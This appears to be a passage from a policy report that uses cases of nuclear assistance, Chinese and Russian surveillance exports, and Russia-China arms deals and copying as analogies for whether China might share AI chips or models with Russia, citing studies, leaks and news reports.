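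In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2010) sets out three conditions that make a nuclear transfer more likely. The first is that the supplier is too weak to invade the recipient, since a stronger supplier would lose the option of using force once the recipient had nuclear weapons. The second is that the two states share an enemy. The third is that the supplier does not rely on a superpower for protection, because a superpower will usually want to stop the transfer. France's help to Israel from 1959 to 1965 fits because both countries regarded Nasser's Egypt as an enemy and France did not give in to American pressure.

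Kroenig found no support for the common belief that poor states sell nuclear technology because they need the money. That counts against the idea that Russian cash or oil alone would persuade China to share its most sensitive AI technology, though an ordinary sale of chips is a much smaller step than any transfer in his data.

The Soviet case only partly fits Kroenig's theory. China and the Soviet Union had a common enemy in the United States. But the Soviet Union was a superpower with a long land border with China, so by Kroenig's reasoning it should have refused nuclear help from the start. It agreed to help because its leader needed a favour for domestic political reasons, which are not among Kroenig's three conditions. The theory explains the refusal of 1959 better than the accord of 1957.

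One awkward case matters here because only a dozen or so transfers are known from half a century, against thousands of country pairs and years without one. Recoding two or three of them could change the results. Several also involve the same supplier, so they are not independent evidence, and any undiscovered transfers count as non-events. The three conditions are therefore best treated as plausible tendencies.

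Taken at face value, they suggest that China should be more willing to strengthen distant Iran than Russia or North Korea, which border China. They also suggest that China should become more cautious as it grows stronger. Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* did note that China's sensitive nuclear exports had declined.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

China's aid to Pakistan in the 1980s went further than Soviet aid to China, since China reportedly supplied blueprints and enriched uranium close to what Moscow had refused to hand over. The case fits Kroenig's second and third conditions well. Both countries had fought wars with India, and China did not rely on a superpower for protection. Pakistan may also have had something to trade. A.Q. Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment programme, later wrote that Pakistan had helped China with enrichment centrifuges.

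Pakistan then became a supplier itself, to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The Belfer Center's *Exporting the Bomb* dates these transfers, made with Khan's help, to between 1987 and 2002. How much Pakistan's leaders knew and approved is still disputed. If Khan was acting largely for himself, we can learn little from his sales about how states make strategic decisions, and money may have mattered more than Kroenig's results suggest.

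The network also shows that a secret can spread beyond the state it was shared with. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it handed over bomb blueprints with Chinese text on them, which had apparently come from China through Pakistan. China had presumably shared the design twenty years earlier to strengthen Pakistan against India. Despite having the blueprints, Libya had no bomb, and it lacked the experienced scientists who had let China carry on without Soviet help.

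### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear technology and AI are both strategic, and both have civilian and military uses. Khrushchev first offered China a reactor for peaceful research, and the people who trained on it helped lay the foundation for a weapons programme. Chips sold to a Russian bank for its chatbot could likewise be used to train people or run models for the Russian army, so a promise of civilian use would not reassure anyone for long.

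AI chips come from a different kind of supplier, though. In 1957 the Soviet state owned the reactors and enrichment machines, and Khrushchev could more or less decide alone whether to send them. Companies make AI chips in bulk and sell them, so the Khan network may be a better guide to chip sales than the Sino-Soviet accord. A model atomic bomb could hardly have been on a train to Beijing unless Khrushchev had decided to share the technology, but a few hundred Huawei chips could reach Moscow without Xi having decided to share AI with Russia.

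Published models make an even bigger difference. Chinese physicists searched two decades of newspapers and found only one sentence about the hydrogen bomb, which didn't help them, while Russian engineers already have Chinese models to work with. Russia lacks chips, much as China lacked bomb material in 1959. But the Lanzhou plant could keep enriching uranium after the Soviet experts left, and a bomb built in 1964 still worked ten years later. AI chips become outdated much faster, so a seller keeps its leverage for longer than Khrushchev did.

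AI also has no equivalent of the October 1964 explosion, which showed that China had succeeded. Historians know the exact date of that test and still disagree about how much time Soviet aid saved. Help with AI would produce no such date, only models somewhat better than they would otherwise have been. Kroenig's first condition also applies less well to AI, because it assumes that the recipient reaches a point where nobody dares to invade it, and no AI model has yet given its owner that protection. China therefore has less to fear from a Russia with good AI than Moscow had from a China with the bomb, and Russia, which already has nuclear weapons, has less reason to offer a great deal in return.

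The politics of the Soviet case apply better to AI. Moscow gave China the most help when Khrushchev needed political support, and drew back when he felt secure, when China became unpredictable and when he wanted an agreement with the West. Xi does not need Putin's backing to stay in office, so the motive that Shen and Xia put first is missing today. A war over Taiwan might create a similar motive if China needed Russian fuel and weapons. Beijing also has a reason to avoid angering Washington, as Moscow did in 1959, because the United States can again restrict the chips it sells to China.

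Skilled people should matter for AI as they did for nuclear weapons. Russia has many good programmers and mathematicians, so it might do more with incomplete help than Libya did. In chipmaking, a few years of Chinese equipment and instructors would therefore matter more than their number suggests, even if Beijing later called the instructors home. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, although it had fewer than a third of its promised Soviet projects in 1960.

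## Surveillance exports: what the trade data show

Transfers of nuclear technology are so rare that two or three cases can change a statistical result. Researchers can count many more transfers of surveillance technology, because Chinese and Russian companies have sold it to dozens of governments and often announce the deals.

Most of the trade is in four kinds of product. Face-recognition cameras identify people in public places. "Safe city" command centres show police the video from many cameras, often with traffic data. Network filters block websites and apps, sometimes for a whole country. Interception systems let security services read messages and listen to calls.

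### From a metro camera to a police screen

FindFace is a Russian face-recognition program that spread through Iran from 2020. In rough outline, a camera above the turnstiles of a metro station sends video to a server. The software converts each face in the video into a set of numbers and compares these with the numbers for stored faces, such as photographs in a security service's files. A match appears on an operator's screen, and the system logs the sighting.

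*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) describes a promotional video of FindFace running at a station in Tehran. The software circles each passenger's face in green and lists the person's estimated age, gender and emotion. Police can also upload old recordings to identify protesters and arrest them once the streets are quiet. FindFace also maps each person's contacts by tracking who appears with whom. Its maker, NtechLab, says in its promotional material that the software can search 500 million faces in under a second.

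SORM, the Russian standard for intercepting phone and internet traffic, requires each telecoms operator to install monitoring equipment that feeds a control panel at the security services. Officers can search by name, phone number or location, and the operator cannot see whom they are watching, according to Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025). The operator's network also contains a filter that uses deep packet inspection, which examines the content and pattern of internet traffic, to recognise and block particular apps.

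### Who buys from China

Steven Feldstein's AI surveillance index, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2019, was an early count of countries using the technology. *Watching the Watchers* reports that the index found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries and listed Huawei as a supplier to governments in 50. Feldstein had expected to find it mostly in the Gulf states and countries close to China, but just over half of the advanced democracies also used it, according to Business Recorder.

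The index shows whether a country has the technology, but not how much. It probably also misses a lot. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objects that AI cameras, especially those of the Chinese company Hikvision, were already far more widely available than the index shows.

The political scientist Sheena Greitens counted over 80 countries that had bought Chinese systems for policing and public safety by late 2019 (Asia Policy Program, *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China*, 2021). Greitens found in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt its systems, but so were countries with high crime rates. These are correlations, and countries that matter strategically to China probably buy more of everything from it.

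Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with that problem in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They added company websites and news reports to Feldstein's sources, had people check each deal, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. They then compared each country's surveillance exports with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robots and genomic products. If China simply traded more with some countries, both kinds of export to those countries should have been higher.

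By this measure, China was much more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than its other trade would suggest. It also favoured autocracies and weak democracies, which were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to have a surveillance deal with China, relative to its other advanced exports. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. American surveillance exports showed no such bias.

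Among the 100 largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 surveillance deals each, 2.2 of them with China. Strong democracies averaged 18.2, of which 1.6 were with China. China therefore supplied about a quarter of the first group's deals and under a tenth of the second's. But because strong democracies made so many more deals, China's deals were split nearly evenly between the two groups.

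Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year rose by about 7 percentage points. Deals did not rise in the years before the unrest, and purchases from the United States did not follow a similar pattern. The basic estimate is only marginally significant, though it gets somewhat stronger after allowing for each country's own trend over time. The measure of unrest is also very broad, since it counts news reports of investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

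Two other limits matter more for judging whether autocracies help each other. The study puts autocracies and weak democracies in one category, so it can't show whether full autocracies prefer to buy from China. It also counts deals without measuring their size, because the researchers could find a contract value for only about 5% of them.

### Inside a Chinese filtering company

Leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, show who controls a system after it is sold, which press releases rarely explain. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's national internet censorship system. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and MESA Lab, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appeared online. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that many of Geedge's engineers came from the laboratory.

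Geedge's main product is a filter called the Tiangou Secure Gateway. The company has worked for the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and for a fifth country that InterSecLab, one of the groups that studied the files, could not identify. In Myanmar, the junta's National Cyber Security Center manages the filter, which covers 26 data centres and about 33.4 million users (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*).

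Geedge's clients decide what to block. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes an interface where local staff choose which VPNs (tools for getting around censorship) to block or allow. But Geedge keeps the core software to itself and updates it remotely from China. Its licences also expire. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that Geedge set the time limits with a program from a subsidiary of the French company Thales, although Thales says Geedge's software can work without that program.

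The arrangement also brings information back to China. Geedge runs a shared database of VPN servers, so when one client finds a server, the others can block it almost immediately. Besides payment and its clients' dependence, Geedge gains a product that improves as more governments use it. Data on clients' internet users has also reached students at MESA Lab.

Ablove, Walker and colleagues published the first analysis of the filter's source code, *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, in August 2026. They built a working copy and found peculiarities in it that they could also detect in the Great Firewall. China is therefore exporting something close to what it uses at home, whereas Moscow supplied outdated R-2 missiles. China can be more generous here because Myanmar cannot use a filter to attack it.

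The working copy also shows why Geedge would want to keep its code secret. Since the leak, a client with good engineers could try to run the filter without paying, though it would lack Geedge's updates and the shared database.

Software updates to exported surveillance systems may soon include more AI. Vanderbilt University found documents showing that Geedge is developing tools to estimate a person's "political risk" from internet activity, location and phone records, according to HRIC (2026). Tong and Cai note that clients can receive features first tested in China through ordinary updates, so existing customers might not need a new contract to get such a tool.

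### Russia's exports to its neighbours

Recorded Future, a security company, identified at least eight Russian firms selling SORM equipment to Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua. Some of these countries also copied Russia's rules. Belarus, for example, has required telecoms companies to install SORM equipment since 2010. Much of the evidence comes from the sellers' customer lists. The case is weaker for Cuba and Nicaragua, whose laws do not mention SORM by name.

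Price and familiarity explain much of this trade. A Kyrgyz parliamentary committee calculated in 2012 that Russian equipment would cost a third as much as the equivalent from Verint, a US-Israeli company. A Nicaraguan internet provider praised a SORM-compatible product for its cost and Russian-language support, but also said it wanted to back a Russian manufacturer.

Recorded Future thinks Russian intelligence can probably get into many of these systems. It infers this from the sellers' close ties to the security services and does not document a specific case of Russia doing so. If it is right, a cheap sale may be worth more to Moscow than the money it brings in.

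Russian officials promote such exports too. NDTV reported that Nikolai Patrushev, then head of Russia's Security Council, gathered foreign security officials in St Petersburg to hear how Russian companies could help them control their national networks. They included officials from Brazil as well as Iran and China.

### Iran buys from both

NtechLab authorised an Iranian company to install FindFace in August 2019. The contracts that Abdelilah and Métézeau describe are small. One from 2021 provided live face recognition for 200 cameras, with no time limit, for about €180,000, or €900 per camera. The buyers were shell companies connected to the security services, and an internal document confirmed that the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry used the software.

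It is less clear how widely Iran uses the software. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of "Surveillance and Interception" on Citizens* (2025) concluded that Iran still lacked the technical capacity for full face recognition. In February 2026 Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* covered similar research, which found that the authorities made up for weak cameras with identity and SIM-card databases. The contracts are strong evidence that Iran has the software, but 200 cameras would cover only a small part of a city like Tehran. All of this evidence may be consistent if face recognition works at some metro stations and universities but not across the country.

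Chinese companies supply many of Iran's surveillance cameras through local distributors. Kharon found that one distributor for the camera maker Tiandy listed 18 offices across Iran in July 2025. The United States put Tiandy on a trade blacklist in 2022, partly for helping the Revolutionary Guards get American goods. China's main police academy has also trained Iranian officers since 2015.

China's help with Iran's internet controls is harder to trace. In 2010 the Chinese company ZTE signed a $130 million contract for a nationwide monitoring system, according to Michael Caster's *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls*. Caster, who co-wrote a report on the subject for the human rights group ARTICLE 19, believes Iran has modelled its national network on China's. But RFE/RL's *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says* quotes him as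 saying there was "no smoking gun" for direct Chinese involvement in building that network.

### How much the buyers learn

Most buyers can use these systems, and some can maintain them. The Lowy Institute describes an Iranian industry that can install, connect and maintain Chinese cameras. Uzbekistan has gone a little further with SORM. A state centre there tests and certifies the equipment and does some development work.

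| System | What the buyer can do | What the seller keeps | Who can see the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geedge filter | Choose what to block | Core software, updates, expiring licences | The client, Geedge staff, students at MESA Lab |
| SORM abroad | Run searches, and in Uzbekistan certify equipment | Most design and manufacturing | Local security services, probably Russia's too |
| FindFace in Iran | Run it indefinitely and resell it locally | Probably the source code | Iranian agencies; Russian access unknown |
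| Chinese cameras in Iran | Install, connect and maintain them | Design and manufacturing | Iranian agencies; Chinese access unknown |

This fits the prediction that countries export finished goods before designs. Iran's experience also suggests that using an AI product does little to help a country learn to make one. After Iran had been using FindFace for about six years, an Iranian with close knowledge of the industry told Abdelilah and Métézeau that it was better than anything on the domestic market, where no product could recognise moving faces in live video.

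### Political export or ordinary commerce

How buyers use these exports is the best evidence that they strengthen autocracy. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) found that Geedge gave Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar technology they had not had before. In Myanmar, it helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, after the 2021 coup.

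Beraja and colleagues also found that election quality fell more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter buyers. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused this, because a government cracking down may both buy cameras and rig elections. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less precise.

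Most surveillance exports, however, look like normal business. Brookings (2022) notes that democracies buy these systems too, partly to reduce police workloads. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Canadian company Sandvine and built on the hardware Sandvine had left behind. Israeli companies have also sold surveillance systems to Central Asian governments, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy International uncovers widespread surveillance throughout Central Asia*.

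China's advantage may also come from its home market. Beraja and colleagues found in earlier work that companies with Chinese police contracts got access to large amounts of government data, developed more products and became more likely to export. Such companies do not need instructions from Beijing to look for customers abroad.

The two cases partly address different questions, since a company that only wants money can still help a dictator stay in power. The evidence that Beijing directs the sales is weak. Tong and Cai found no explicit state orders in the Geedge files, although they point out that China's official plans call for cooperation with partner countries on network security. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (2022) describes an interplay between Chinese strategy and local demand. That seems about right, though demand probably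 matters more. Beijing approves of these exports and sometimes trains the people who use them, but each sale isn't necessarily a decision to help another autocracy.

### A weak guide to chips, a better one to hosted models

A seller risks very little by exporting surveillance technology. In the earlier calculation, S and p × H are both close to zero, because Chinese companies can make plenty of cameras and Ethiopia cannot do China much harm with a filter. The same is not true of AI chips or unpublished model weights, so we could learn little from even thousands of camera sales about whether China will share either.

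Geedge's approach would suit remote access to AI much better. A Chinese company could sell a foreign ministry a subscription to an unpublished model, and might also learn from the ministry's queries. But Russia builds its own interception systems and probably has access to the ones it sells to its neighbours, so its officials know better than most what a supplier might see.

Sanctions also seem to have affected companies differently. Tiandy's products remained on sale in Iran after the United States blacklisted the company, but many analysts think Huawei has become more cautious there, according to Caster. Huawei's caution is a problem for Russia, which would need its chips in quantities much harder to hide than a few FindFace licences.

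## Arms deals, copying and spying between Russia and China

Weapons are riskier to share than surveillance cameras because the buyer can take them apart to study them and could one day use them against the seller. Russia has still sold China fighter aircraft since the early 1990s, so the arms trade shows how wary partners share technology they want to protect. Russia was the supplier for most of this period, but since 2022 China has also been supplying Russia's arms factories, which is closer to the situation in AI.

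### The licence to build the Su-27

China ordered 12 Su-27 fighters in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and later bought 24 more. Moscow needed customers so badly that it accepted poor-quality goods in exchange for weapons.

In 1996 Russia went further and sold Shenyang Aircraft Corporation a licence to build 200 of the fighters, under the name J-11, for $2.7 billion. The study *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* reports that the head of the Sukhoi design bureau negotiated the deal without Moscow's approval, then presented it to President Yeltsin's government as settled. One of the deepest transfers in the relationship therefore began with a company that needed revenue.

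The licence barred China from exporting the J-11 and required it to buy the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) from Russia. As the theory predicts, China could make most of the aircraft but could not fly it without Russian parts.

Shenyang received the manufacturing documents and the first complete kits in 1997. It assembled two aircraft so badly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them, and it finished only five in the first three years. Then it improved quickly. As Shenyang learned to make more of the parts, the Russian factory put fewer into each kit. By late 2004 Russia had delivered 105 kits, and Shenyang had built fighters from 95 of them.

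China had earlier tried to build a Soviet fighter with much less help. In 1961 the Soviet Union licensed China to build the MiG-21 and sent three sample aircraft and 20 kits, but cooperation ended before all the technical documents arrived. Chinese engineers had to work out the rest, and China did not approve the aircraft for mass production until 1979, when it was already obsolete. The Cultural Revolution caused part of that delay by driving many engineers from their work. Even so, the full documents and visiting technicians that Shenyang received in the 1990s probably saved it years.

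While still assembling kits, China began to reverse engineer the systems Russia had kept out of the licence. The result was the J-11B, a version with about 90% Chinese-designed parts. It broke the agreement because China no longer had to buy Russian radar and avionics.

Accounts differ on who then ended the deal. According to *China's Quest*, Russia cancelled the remaining 95 kits after it discovered the Chinese version. The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia* says China cancelled them in 2004, on the grounds that the Su-27 no longer met its needs. Both may be true, since by then China had less use for the kits and Russia had less reason to send them. But if China cancelled first, the broken licence is poor evidence that distrust stops deals, because it would show only that China stopped buying once it no longer needed Russia as a seller.

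The engine was much harder to replace. China's own engine took twice as long as the Russian one to reach the same thrust, a delay that could kill a pilot who had to restart it in flight. So China kept importing Russian engines for the J-11 and its other modern fighter, the J-10. By withholding the engine, Russia preserved some of its leverage for much longer than the few years it had gained by withholding the radar and avionics.

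### A lean decade, then the Su-35 and the S-400

Russian arms sales to China averaged $2–3 billion a year from 1991 to 2005, according to Hamilton and Stent's *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (2026), a study funded by the US European Command. They then fell to an average of just over $600 million a year from 2006 to 2014, according to CSIS's *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Most of that was for engines, components and a few helicopters, and the two countries did not agree on the sale of any major new weapon.

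Fear of copying was one cause, but China was also making more of its own weapons and needed fewer Russian ones. Refusing to sell an aircraft also did not always protect its design. In about 2000, Ukraine sold China a single Su-33, the version of the Su-27 that flies from aircraft carriers. Russia refused to sell China two more in 2006, according to The National Interest, but China developed its own carrier fighter from the one it had bought from Ukraine.

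The Su-35, a much improved descendant of the Su-27, is the clearest case of distrust slowing a sale. According to AIN's *China Finally Signs Sukhoi Su-35 Warplanes* (2015), China first showed interest in 2008, formally applied in 2011 and reached a preliminary agreement in 2012, but the two sides did not sign a contract until November 2015. Russia suspected that China would buy a few aircraft and copy them. CCAS's *China-Russia* explains that Russia therefore pressed China to take 48, so that it would earn more before any copy appeared. China held out for 24, and Russia agreed to that number.

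Russia had delivered all 24 Su-35 fighter jets to China by April 2019, for $2.5 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Completes Delivery of Su-35 Fighter Jets to China for $2.5Bln* (2019). It also sold China the S-400, an air defence system that can hit aircraft up to 400 kilometres away, under a 2014 contract worth at least $1.9 billion. The United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's procurement department in September 2018 for buying the jets and the S-400, but Russia still delivered the remaining aircraft. Such sanctions have little effect on a military procurement department because it sells nothing in America.

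Both sales were shallow. China could use the weapons and do some of the maintenance, but it got no licence to make either.

CSIS argues that Russia gave way mainly because it needed Chinese support after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and the West imposed sanctions. The Russian defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov gave the same reason in The Moscow Times' *In Arms Trade, China Is Taking Advantage of Russian Desperation*, calling the possible loss of technology an "inevitable risk" that Russia took for political support. Kashin (2016), in *Why Is China Buying Russian Fighter Jets?*, disagrees, pointing out that talks on both weapons began before the Ukrainian revolution and that the two sides had settled most of their differences by 2014. CSIS itself dates the decision to revive the arms trade to 2012. Isolation from the West probably made Russia more willing to compromise, but it can't have been the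 original reason.

Some Russian experts had also become less worried about copying. Kashin thought it highly unlikely that China could copy the Su-35's engines or radar in any reasonable time, and that China mainly wanted the plane as a benchmark for its own fighters. He told The EurAsian Times that reverse engineering had not driven any company out of the Chinese market. By this reasoning, a seller can tolerate copying as long as its next product is ready before the copy is.

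Russia still withheld a lot from China. It delivered simplified export versions of its most important weapons, declined to sell the RD-180 rocket engine, and seemed likely to refuse to sell the Iskander missile too. It also avoided selling ground combat vehicles, bombers and land-attack missiles, the weapons that would be most dangerous to Russia in a war with China.

### Help with designs and production

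In October 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. Dahlgren noted in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (2019) that China had several long-range radars but no warning system on the scale of Russia's or America's. Such a system is among the most sensitive technologies a nuclear power has, because its leaders might have to rely on it to decide within minutes whether to launch their own missiles.

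Russia's known help is much more modest than what Putin announced. The head of Vympel, a Russian company, confirmed that his firm was working on simulations of a warning system, according to an analysis by the Russian International Affairs Council. CSIS found only one official contract, for software, although Russia was reportedly giving other technical advice. As of 2026, Hamilton and Stent see no evidence of advanced cooperation on the system. If Russia has mostly supplied software and advice, China may have gained some ability to design its own system, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Russia had less reason to withhold help on this project than on others, because a warning system would not help China attack Russia.

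Some nominally joint projects have mainly been a way for China to learn from Russia. For a new heavy-lift helicopter, Russia agreed to provide technical support, a transmission and a tail rotor, and was reportedly also transferring the core design technologies of its Mi-26. The Chinese chief designer, Wu Ximing, said he aimed to learn from Russia's strength in transmissions and close the gap. Sharing design technology is the deepest kind of transfer, but the Mi-26 first flew in the 1970s.

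The best evidence of Russians teaching Chinese engineers to make something comes from a gunpowder factory in Perm. Moiseienko's *Russia Is Arming China with Record Helicopter Deliveries, Military Technology, and Training* describes leaked documents about a 2017 contract under which Russia would pass on to the Chinese arms maker NORINCO the technology for making spherical propellant, the powder that drives bullets and mortar rounds. The project stalled for about three years because the Chinese customer did not pay, then restarted in 2024.

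According to the factory's training schedule, Chinese specialists worked through the entire production process in Perm in June 2025, from preparing raw materials to checking the finished powder. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, approved their visit. The project also included adapting production lines for the customer. Moiseienko writes for a Ukrainian outlet that wants tougher sanctions on Russia, but the quoted documents give specific dates, calibres and production stages.

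This transfer is deep, but the technology is mature and Russia could share it without losing much. The Russians held the training sessions inside a working plant, where their guests could practise each step under supervision. Judging by the history of tacit knowledge, this is roughly how such training should be done. The Soviet advisers who were afraid to answer questions in the 1950s did not provide it.

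### The airborne deal in the Black Moon leak

In 2025 a hacktivist group called Black Moon obtained about 800 pages of contracts and related papers from the Russian arms industry. They describe a plan to equip and train a battalion of Chinese paratroopers, who could land with armoured vehicles near the ports and airfields of Taiwan. RUSI's *How Russia is Helping China Prepare to Seize Taiwan*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, lists the main items:

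- 37 BMD-4M light assault vehicles
- 11 Sprut-SDM1 self-propelled anti-tank guns
- 11 BTR-MDM armoured personnel carriers
- several command and observation vehicles
- parachute systems that let special forces glide 30 to 80 kilometres

Under the deal, Russia would train the vehicles' drivers and crews at its own factories, and Russian instructors would then train the whole battalion in China. Russia would also give technical documentation to a new repair centre there. RUSI thinks this would eventually let China produce and modernise the equipment itself.

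China does not obviously need the vehicles, because it already has comparable ones. RUSI also calculates that dropping the full battalion would take about 35 Il-76 transport aircraft, and China has 26. RUSI concludes that China is mainly paying for training and command procedures, because Russian paratroopers have combat experience that Chinese ones lack. The vehicles would serve partly as teaching equipment. For electronics, however, Russia has to fit Chinese communications and command systems, which RUSI describes as technically better.

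RUSI judged that the papers appeared genuine and reported independent checks of details in them, but warned that someone might have altered or left out parts. Reporters for the Kyiv Independent's *Secret visits to Moscow by China's military expose deep defense cooperation* also checked the papers against leaked flight records, customs data and court records, and used face-recognition software to find photographs of the Chinese officers named in the papers. They identified 40 Chinese officers and arms-industry employees who had visited Russia. Flight records, for example, showed one delegation arriving in Moscow two days before an inspection the papers describe.

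China asked for the equipment in April 2022, a little over a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two sides agreed on the main purchases in August 2023. They appear to have signed the contract only on 15 October 2024. The leaked contract is an unsigned draft, so the Kyiv Independent infers the date from a later note. The contract is worth about $585 million, with 30% due in 2025.

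The same papers mention a separate contract from November 2023 for Il-78MK-90A tankers, which can also drop vehicles. Customs records show that a subsidiary of Rostec, Russia's state arms conglomerate, sent technical documents for the Il-78 to China's military procurement bureau in April 2024. This is good evidence of a serious deal, but it does not show that Russia delivered any aircraft.

There is also no proof that China has received the armoured vehicles. The leaked papers end in May 2025. Russia promised the main vehicles within a year and a half of the first payment, so even if China paid on time in 2025, they would be due between mid-2026 and mid-2027. Some of the guns and parachute systems would take longer. An earlier contract gives reason to doubt that Russia will deliver on time. In 2019 Russia agreed to write software for commanding Chinese airborne troops, under the codename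 "Sword". It was supposed to finish by the end of 2022 but was still working on the software in 2025.

If the deal goes ahead, Russia will be selling ground combat vehicles, which CSIS had listed among the things Russia withheld. The change is probably due to war and isolation. But 37 light vehicles would make little difference in a land war along a border of more than 4,000 kilometres, so the sale is less risky for Russia than the break with past policy suggests.

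### Chinese parts for Russian weapons

Since 2022 Russia has needed Chinese goods more urgently than China has needed Russian weapons. Western governments keep a list of the 50 types of goods that matter most for Russian arms production, including chips, navigation instruments and machinery for making electronics. China has exported nearly $18 billion of these goods to Russia since the invasion, including more than $4 billion in 2025, according to Hamilton and Stent. China provides over 85% of Russia's imports of these goods.

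China has also sent Russia far more equipment for making chips and other semiconductor devices. Exports in 2024 and 2025 combined were more than 550 times those in 2021. That ratio exaggerates the increase, because it compares two years with one and because Russia had previously bought most of this equipment elsewhere. It also doesn't measure quality, and machines for making simple transistors would not help Russia make AI chips. Still, China is evidently willing to supply some production equipment as well as finished goods.

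Ratzan (2025) reports in *China-Russia-Ukraine* that Russia's Votkinsk plant, which makes Iskander ballistic missiles, imported more than $11 million worth of machinery, mostly from China. Such machines will outlast any shipment of chips. Some Western electronics also pass through China on their way to Russia.

Large state-owned companies take part too. C4ADS (2022), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 281 previously unreported shipments of sensitive goods from subsidiaries of China Poly Group to Russian defence organisations. The Kyiv Independent cites a Wall Street Journal report that AVIC, China's main aircraft maker, sent Su-35 parts to a Rostec subsidiary after the invasion, so Russia was getting some parts for its own fighter from a former customer. AVIC and NORINCO were already under American sanctions, which fits the expectation that the companies that trade are those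 with little more to lose from sanctions. Other exporters were more careful, and Chinese sales of the listed goods fell steeply in the first half of 2024, after the US Treasury threatened secondary sanctions.

Some of the trade involves AI that runs on small devices. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone, which reportedly uses AI to choose its own targets, and found a Chinese-made minicomputer inside. Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026) describes an order its investigators placed with a company in Hangzhou for 500 spools of the optical fibre that connects some drones to their pilots, along with AI modules that let a drone follow vehicles or soldiers. The company sent an invoice addressed to a Russian firm in Vladivostok. The fibre accounted for about $695,000 of the quoted total of just over $700,000, so the AI modules apparently added little to the price. A computer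 can recognise a tank without frontier chips, and China has far more of these small devices to spare than frontier chips.

Beijing says it has never supplied weapons to either side in the war. As far as anyone can show, this is mostly true of complete weapons. The few known exceptions are the reported use of a Chinese laser against drones and NORINCO's shipment of rifles to a private Russian company. But the distinction between weapons and parts means less and less when Chinese suppliers offer a drone's engine, fibre, minicomputer and targeting module, and Russia only has to assemble them. Beijing seems to decide what to allow based on what others can prove. Selling parts lets it deny involvement and gives it less to answer for if the United States threatens Chinese banks.

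China has also helped with training, which is even harder to trace than shipments of drone parts. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Russia's defence minister had personally approved secret Chinese training of Russian troops the year before. AsiaOne's *Russia approved secret China military training at top level, sources say* (2026) cites two European officials and documents as evidence that at least four generals were involved. Some of the trainees went back to fight in Ukraine.

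*Shooting Starlink* (Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026) describes secret documents from a series of closed military forums at which Russia and China discussed trading Russian combat experience for Chinese technology. They also discussed a joint air- and missile-defence project and ways to defeat Starlink, the American satellite internet network. Another leak, described in The Insider's *Black Mirror hackers publish second part of Rostec archive*, revealed cooperation on electronic warfare. These are signs of ambition, but presenting a project at a forum is much easier than building a working weapon.

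### Copying, hacking and treason trials

Russian officials have publicly complained about copying at least once. In December 2019 Yevgeny Livadny, who handled intellectual property at Rostec, said that foreigners had copied Russian weapons without permission more than 500 times in 17 years. In TASS's *Russian weapons were illegally copied 500 times abroad over 17 years*, he gives this figure for all countries and names China as a major offender, with copies of engines, Sukhoi aircraft and air defence systems. He added that Russia could not sue because it had not registered patents abroad. Later accounts, including the one by CSIS, attribute all 500 cases to China.

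Lists of copied weapons can also mislead by including weapons that China first built legally. The list in Hamilton and Stent includes the Tu-16 bomber and the MiG-21, both of which Moscow had licensed China to build before the two countries fell out. What Russians call theft is sometimes China continuing to build a weapon without permission after a legal transfer ended. A country that shares an AI design would likewise have to worry about how its partner uses it after the partnership ends, as well as about cheating during it.

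In June 2025 The New York Times reported on an internal planning document in which the FSB, Russia's security service, called China "the enemy" and described a "tense and dynamically developing" intelligence struggle. The FSB claimed that China had tried harder since 2022 to recruit Russian officials, experts and businesspeople. It told its officers to collect data from the Chinese messaging app WeChat and to warn Russians who worked closely with China that Beijing was seeking military secrets.

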